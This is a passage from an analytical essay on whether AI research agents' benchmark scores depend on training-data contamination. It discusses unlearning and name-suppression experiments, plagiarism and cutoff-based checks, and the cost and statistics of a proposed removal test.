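| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 31.4 | 39% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | 17.9 | 19% | 0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | 20.8 | 21% | 0.2 |

The range of 19 to 39% is therefore a relative drop. In percentage points, the average drop is 23.2.

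The results behind these averages varied widely between algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success with Dijkstra's algorithm fell only from 100% to 93%, because the model could still describe and carry out the steps without the name. Its success fell from 70% to zero with the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which splits a network in two by cutting the connections with the lowest total weight. In one trial with names blocked, the model's first program checked only cuts that separate a single point from the rest of the network.

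One explanation is that the name helps the model recall the rest of the algorithm. If so, much of the model's original success depended on recall. Another is that blocking tokens disrupts the model's normal reasoning. The list of blocked tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm had 42 entries, including the single letters V and E, which programmers commonly use for the points and connections of a network. It also included the names of algorithms that the model might otherwise have compared or ruled out.

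The results on AIME25, a math exam, suggest that disruption explains part of the drop for the two smaller models. It is a weaker explanation for the larger ones, which lost almost nothing on AIME25 but 18 to 21 points on recovery. However, a math exam may require fewer algorithm names than a programming problem. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the four models lost 3.7 points on average. A better control would block the names for one algorithm while the model works on an unrelated one. If success fell just as far, the cause would be disruption.

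*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead removes the technical terms from the problem and presents well-known discoveries as conceptual puzzles. A model can still recognize such a puzzle and recall the answer by name. Name suppression is designed to prevent that recall, but neither method removes any knowledge from the model.

So the size of the drop matters when interpreting the unlearning results. Unlearning lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's recovery rate by 50.6 points, while blocking names alone lowered it by 22.8. For Gemma-4-12B, the drops were 45.1 and 31.4 points. The two interventions may cause different failures, but a model can clearly succeed much less often without forgetting anything.

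### An upper bound or a learned refusal

Unlearning may leave traces of an algorithm that help the model find it again, so Zhao and colleagues interpret their recovery rates as an approximate upper bound on what the models could do with no knowledge of the algorithms. As in a contamination test, leftover knowledge raises the measured rate and any harm from unlearning lowers it, so the rate is an upper bound only if the harm is the smaller effect.

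There are good reasons to expect some harm. Unlearning starts with thousands of examples in which the model denies knowledge, and the judge is then instructed to penalize the behavior that the later test requires. For Dijkstra's algorithm, an answer gets no reward if it correctly states the central idea anywhere in its reasoning or code, even if the model presents the idea as "a fresh derivation". One training question is close to the test problem: it asks for the most efficient greedy algorithm for shortest paths from a single source. Reinforcement learning could therefore have taught the model to avoid the right idea, whether it remembered it or had just worked it out.

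The check on forgetting can't rule out that a model has only learned to refuse questions about the algorithm. It uses about 50 questions per algorithm, and the multiple-choice ones offer "I am not sure" as an option. The judge counts an algorithm as forgotten if the model seems never to have studied it, or if there isn't enough information to tell, so a model that had learned to refuse would pass easily.

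The results with step-by-step hints are evidence against the simplest form of this worry, since the models wrote the forgotten algorithm when the problem described it. They may still have learned not to propose it themselves. In April, Zhao and colleagues also used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, to reduce any hidden knowledge left after unlearning. Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered the same set of algorithms afterward, which is some evidence that its successes did not depend on leftover knowledge. However, a distilled model would also imitate any learned avoidance.

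The recovery rates could be too high or too low, especially since unlearning doesn't reliably match retraining and each rate comes from a single unlearning run. The experimenters could measure part of the harm by changing the judge's instructions to penalize recalled descriptions but allow derivations, although the judge would often struggle to tell them apart. A vintage model with a cutoff before the algorithm's publication would avoid the problem, because nobody would have trained it to hide the answer.

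These experiments don't show what frontier models can do. All the unlearned models were small, and the name-suppression results suggest that size matters a lot. With names blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, in 2% of trials, while Qwen3.8-27B recovered it in 94%. For Strassen's algorithm, the rates were 0% and 38%. The larger model still had whatever it had learned about both algorithms, so its success isn't rediscovery, but it depended much less on the names.

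## What ML research benchmarks check now and what a removal test would need

The rediscovery experiments tested small models on well-known algorithms. For the agents that now compete on ML research benchmarks, no published study appears to have retrained a model without the target papers or notebooks and compared the scores. Benchmark developers use cheaper checks instead. Some can reveal exposure to these documents or copying from them, but none measures how much a score depends on them.

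### Familiar posts and reworded descriptions

Chan and colleagues ran two such checks for MLE-bench in 2024, using GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. They first measured how familiar the model was with each competition by averaging the probability its base model gave to each token in the main competition page and the five most popular discussion posts, which were usually by winners explaining their methods. Familiarity did not correlate with GPT-4o's score.

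This is weak evidence because it compares different competitions. The most discussed competitions may also be the hardest to win, and that difficulty could hide any help from the write-ups. A plainly written post can also score as familiar even if the model never trained on it.

In the second check, they rewrote all 75 task descriptions to remove the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent didn't need. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The standard errors were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.4 points, which would be more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals, to a gain of 2.2 points.

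Rewriting a competition's description changes what the agent reads during the test but not what it learned in training, so even a very precise result would not settle whether the medals depended on the write-ups. An agent that learned from the winner's notebook to keep each patient's scans together could still do so without recognizing the competition.

### New code for an old idea

MLE-bench also disqualifies an agent's program if Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarized code, finds it more than 60% similar to any of the competition's top 50 notebooks. Chan and colleagues found no plagiarism among the medal-winning programs.

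*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether its agent's programs were copied from Kaggle discussion posts. The model labelled each pair of program and post "Same" if the program was just a pasted copy and "Novel" otherwise. It labelled all 75 pairs "Novel", covering 25 posts from 7 of the 22 competitions in the test. The programs came from the Gemini 2.0 Flash version of the agent, which won medals in 44% of attempts. The check did not cover the Gemini 2.5 Pro version, which produced the headline result of 64%. The check was also too easy to pass, since a program can follow every step of a winner's post without containing any pasted text.

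*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports the largest check. Their agent, Malena, used the model GLM 5.2 and won medals in 62.5% of attempts on 30 MLE-bench competitions. They compared its programs with 1,350 real Kaggle solutions, making 924,750 pairs, and measured each pair's *containment*, the share of the smaller file's tokens that also appear in the other file. A pair would be flagged only if both its containment and its longest matching passage exceeded the 95th percentile for pairs of human solutions, and none was.

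Most of these pairs paired a program with a solution to a different competition. A separate check, limited to programs and solutions from the same competition, covered only 62,207 pairs. The result is still good evidence against copied code, because 99% of Malena's pairs scored 0.020 or less, well below the containment threshold of 0.143.

The same check would miss the notebook's effect in the medical scan example. Suppose the agent writes a 1,000-token program that matches the winner's notebook only in a 15-token line that keeps each patient's scans together. Containment is 0.015, about a tenth of the threshold, even though the agent may have won the medal because of that line.

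Malena's own runs include a similar case. In a competition to grade eye disease from photos, its versions with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 both used pseudo-labeling, which means training a model partly on its own predictions for unlabeled images. Brilliantov and colleagues describe this as a technique borrowed from the Kaggle community and also say that the two versions rediscovered it independently. Neither run saw the other, but both models may have learned the technique from the same Kaggle posts. The code was new in each case, so its novelty can't show where the idea came from. (Pseudo-labeling is also so widely known that removing the posts about this one competition might change nothing.)

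Brilliantov and colleagues also argue from the model's behavior. If it had memorized the solutions, it should do nearly as well when it writes a program in one response as when it can run code and explore the data, but it did much worse in one response. This counts against verbatim recall of complete programs. It doesn't rule out memory of the winning idea, since an agent that remembers only the idea would still need to run and debug its code.

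Contamination is less of a problem when the aim is to compare two agent designs that use the same model. *AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) makes such a comparison on 16 Kaggle competitions. Its design outranked 71% of human teams on average, compared with 58% for an older design, AIDE. Training data alone can't explain the difference, because both designs used the same model. But AGENTGA launches up to 60 fresh runs per competition, and later runs can inherit code from earlier ones. If the model reproduces a winning trick in one run, later runs can reuse it, so part of AGENTGA's advantage could come from drawing out more of what the model memorized.

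### Before and after the training cutoff

*TML-Bench* (2026) turns off internet access and uses only Kaggle competitions that began after the pretraining cutoff of every model it tests. If the cutoffs are right, the pretraining data contained no write-ups of these competitions, so the models' scores can't depend on having seen them at that stage. Post-training data could still include the write-ups, and so could the pretraining data of newer models.

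Other researchers compare scores on older and newer tasks. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks built from published studies of language models. The agent gets a research question, such as how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage appears in a long input, and must design and run the experiments itself. A language model checks the agent's conclusions against the published findings to produce an F1 score out of 100. The table gives average scores for tasks published before and after each model's cutoff, with the number of tasks in brackets.

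| Difficulty | o4-mini, before | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Wang and colleagues see no consistent advantage on the older tasks, though they caution that the groups are small and the cutoffs approximate. When the tasks are not separated by difficulty, GPT-5 averages 44 on those from before the cutoff and 30 on those from after it. If both groups had the same mix of difficulty as the whole benchmark, the averages would be 41 and 35, so more than half of the gap comes from the newer tasks being harder. For o4-mini, the same adjustment leaves no gap.

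Cui (2026), in *InquiTree*, reached the opposite conclusion using 30 neuroscience papers. The agent chooses which questions to pursue and proposes studies, and the test environment supplies the results as text. Four of the five models did worse on papers published after their cutoffs, which Cui interprets as a sign that their competence comes partly from memory. But the comparison does not separate the papers by difficulty, and the dates are rough. The cutoff listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is September 2025, the month it was released.

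The main reason to distrust both results is an experiment by Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period, then tested eight models. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher on average for papers published after the cutoff. But when they made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of some of the same papers, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff for the three models they tested. Whether a drop appeared therefore depended on how the questions were written.

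GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming problems, when the problems were published after their training cutoffs. When Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite the problem statements so that the same solutions still worked, that clear drop disappeared too.

To find the reason, Zhang and colleagues used 40 papers known to be in the training data of an Olmo 2 model. An influence function ranked the right paper first among 10,000 documents for 78% of the fill-in questions but only 18% of the model-written ones. Influence rankings partly track shared wording, so the papers may still have helped with the model-written questions. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the absence of a drop doesn't rule out contamination.

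FIRE-Bench's questions also come from a language model that analyzed the papers, so finding no consistent drop is weak evidence that the agents didn't benefit from training on them. Question style can't fully explain the disagreement with InquiTree, because Cui's tasks came from papers in much the same way. Even a drop would be hard to interpret, because newer papers may be harder or may build on other recent work that the model also lacks, as with the vintage models.

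### Designing the test

A removal test would start with one competition and a model whose developer has the data from every stage of training. The competition should be one in which the existing agent wins a medal about half the time, since an agent that almost never wins has no success to lose. The experimenter would then take these steps:

1. List the target documents before training anything. The rule could be to include every document that describes a solution to this competition, whoever wrote it.
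2. Remove them from pretraining, mid-training and post-training, along with any demonstrations by other models that had trained on them.
3. Prepare a control corpus by removing the same amount of unrelated text from the same stages. Notebooks from unrelated competitions would be a good choice.
4. Train several models on the original corpus, several without the target documents and several on the control corpus, with a different random seed for each model in a group.
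5. Run every model as an agent with the same tools, time limit and hardware, and without web access.
6. Test all the models on sibling tasks as well, so that a double comparison can separate the loss of the answer from the loss of a method.

Step 1 requires more than following Kaggle's own links between notebooks. In *TraceML* (2026), only 8.2% of 4,465 notebook histories were recorded as forks of another notebook, but 23.7% had at least one version nearly identical to another notebook's code. All of these matches were within a single competition. Some probably come from a shared starter template rather than a shared solution, so someone would still have to read them.

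Post-training matters because developers now build training tasks that closely resemble the test. *K2-Horizon* converted Kaggle competitions into practice tasks with the same data layout and submission interface as MLE-bench. Filtering the notebooks out of pretraining would achieve little if developers later trained the agent on the same competition and rewarded it for a good score.

Web access could hide the effect completely, because an agent that had never trained on the notebook could look it up during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on medical exams and reported that, in the worst case, an agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of a benchmark's questions online.

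The models trained on the control corpus are the closest comparison for the models trained without the target documents, because the same amount of text was removed from both corpora. An experimenter with little money could therefore leave out the models trained on the original corpus, but would then not know whether the control removal itself had any effect.

### Attempts and models

Suppose an agent wins medals in 60% of attempts with the documents and 40% without them. The usual formula for the number of attempts needed in each group is

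> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. Telling 55% from 45% would take about 388 attempts per group.

Current evaluations use far fewer attempts. Brilliantov and colleagues had enough compute for only three or four 24-hour attempts per task. Two groups of 94 attempts at a single competition would take 4,512 hours on one graphics processor, about two and a half times as long as one attempt at each of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench.

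The formula also assumes that all the attempts are independent, but attempts by the same model are not. A training run that happens to produce a good agent improves all of them. If *k* is the number of models in each group, *m* the attempts per model and *s* the standard deviation of the medal rate between otherwise identical models, then

> standard error of the difference ≈ √(2 × [*s*²/*k* + 0.24/(*km*)])

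where 0.24 is the variance of a single attempt at a medal rate of 60% or 40%. More attempts shrink only the second term. The table assumes that *s* is 10 percentage points, as in the earlier example of noise between training runs, and that the true difference is 20 points.

| Models per group | Attempts per model | Standard error | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 15.8 points | 24% |
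| 1 | 1,000 | 14.3 points | 29% |
| 4 | 24 | 10.0 points | 52% |
| 8 | 24 | 7.1 points | 81% |

Going from 94 attempts to 1,000 with a single pair of models hardly helps, while eight models with 24 attempts each are enough. (These figures are slightly optimistic, because with so few models the experimenter would also have to estimate *s* from the data.)

Treating attempts by one model as independent also produces false positives. If removing the documents had no effect, an experimenter who trained one model per group and compared 94 attempts from each would still report a significant difference more than a third of the time, instead of 5%. The analysis should therefore compare the models' average medal rates, counting each model once.

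With eight models in each of the three groups, the experimenter would train 24 models and run 576 attempts at the competition. Three attempts per model at each of ten sibling tasks would add 720. Brilliantov and colleagues put the price of 24 hours on an A100 graphics processor at $24 to $85, so all 1,296 attempts would cost roughly $31,000 to $110,000 in hardware, plus the cost of running the language models.

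Retraining any model good enough to win medals regularly would take far more compute than running the attempts. With a smaller model that rarely wins medals, the experimenter could measure the agent's leaderboard percentile instead, which can show improvements too small to earn a medal. However, the percentile might not depend on the removed documents to the same degree as medals do.

### Who could run it

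A developer of a leading model has the corpus, training code and hardware for the test, and could run it on a series of smaller models it already planned to train. Academic researchers could run it with an open corpus such as Olmo 3's, but probably only on models so small that agents using them rarely win medals. The developer benefits from a low estimate of contamination, and a weak search for copies of the target documents would produce one, so it could let outside evaluators choose the competition and the documents.

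Outsiders who have a model's parameters but not its training data can look for signs that it was exposed to particular documents. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to do this for source code. Entrants could inspect the model's internals and had to decide which files it had trained on. The final evaluation used a model and dataset that the organizers had held back. Even a reliable method of this kind would show only that a model had trained on a file, not whether its performance depended on that file.

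Evidence that a document was absent from training is more useful than evidence that it was present. If none of the target documents was in any stage of training, the agent's success can't depend on them, and no retraining is needed to establish this. A corpus search can therefore show that a result is uncontaminated if the search is thorough and the list of target documents is complete, but it can't show that a result is contaminated under the removal standard.

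Outsiders without access to the parameters or the training data can still test the agent on newly written competitions. If it does as well on these as on old ones of similar difficulty, the old scores probably don't overstate its ability on new tasks by much. The agent could still depend on a paper that taught it a method it now uses on old and new tasks alike.

### Problems with no published answer

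A model can't have learned the answer to a problem that nobody had solved when its training ended. If a model finds the first fast algorithm for a long-standing problem, for example, no paper, repository or forum post containing that algorithm was available during training, so an experimenter would have no answer document to remove.

The model would presumably still have learned methods from the existing literature on the problem. Removing all of that literature from the training data might well prevent the discovery, but that would show only that the model needed to know the field, as a human researcher would.

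NatureBench, an existing benchmark of open scientific research tasks, comes close to this case. An agent succeeds on a task by beating the best published result. Malena's best submission did so 22% of the time with GLM 5.2 and 27% with Kimi K3. An agent can't beat the published result just by reproducing the published method, but it could have started from that method and improved it. To measure how much of the success came from the improvement, an experimenter could remove the original paper from training and then give it to every agent at the start of the test.
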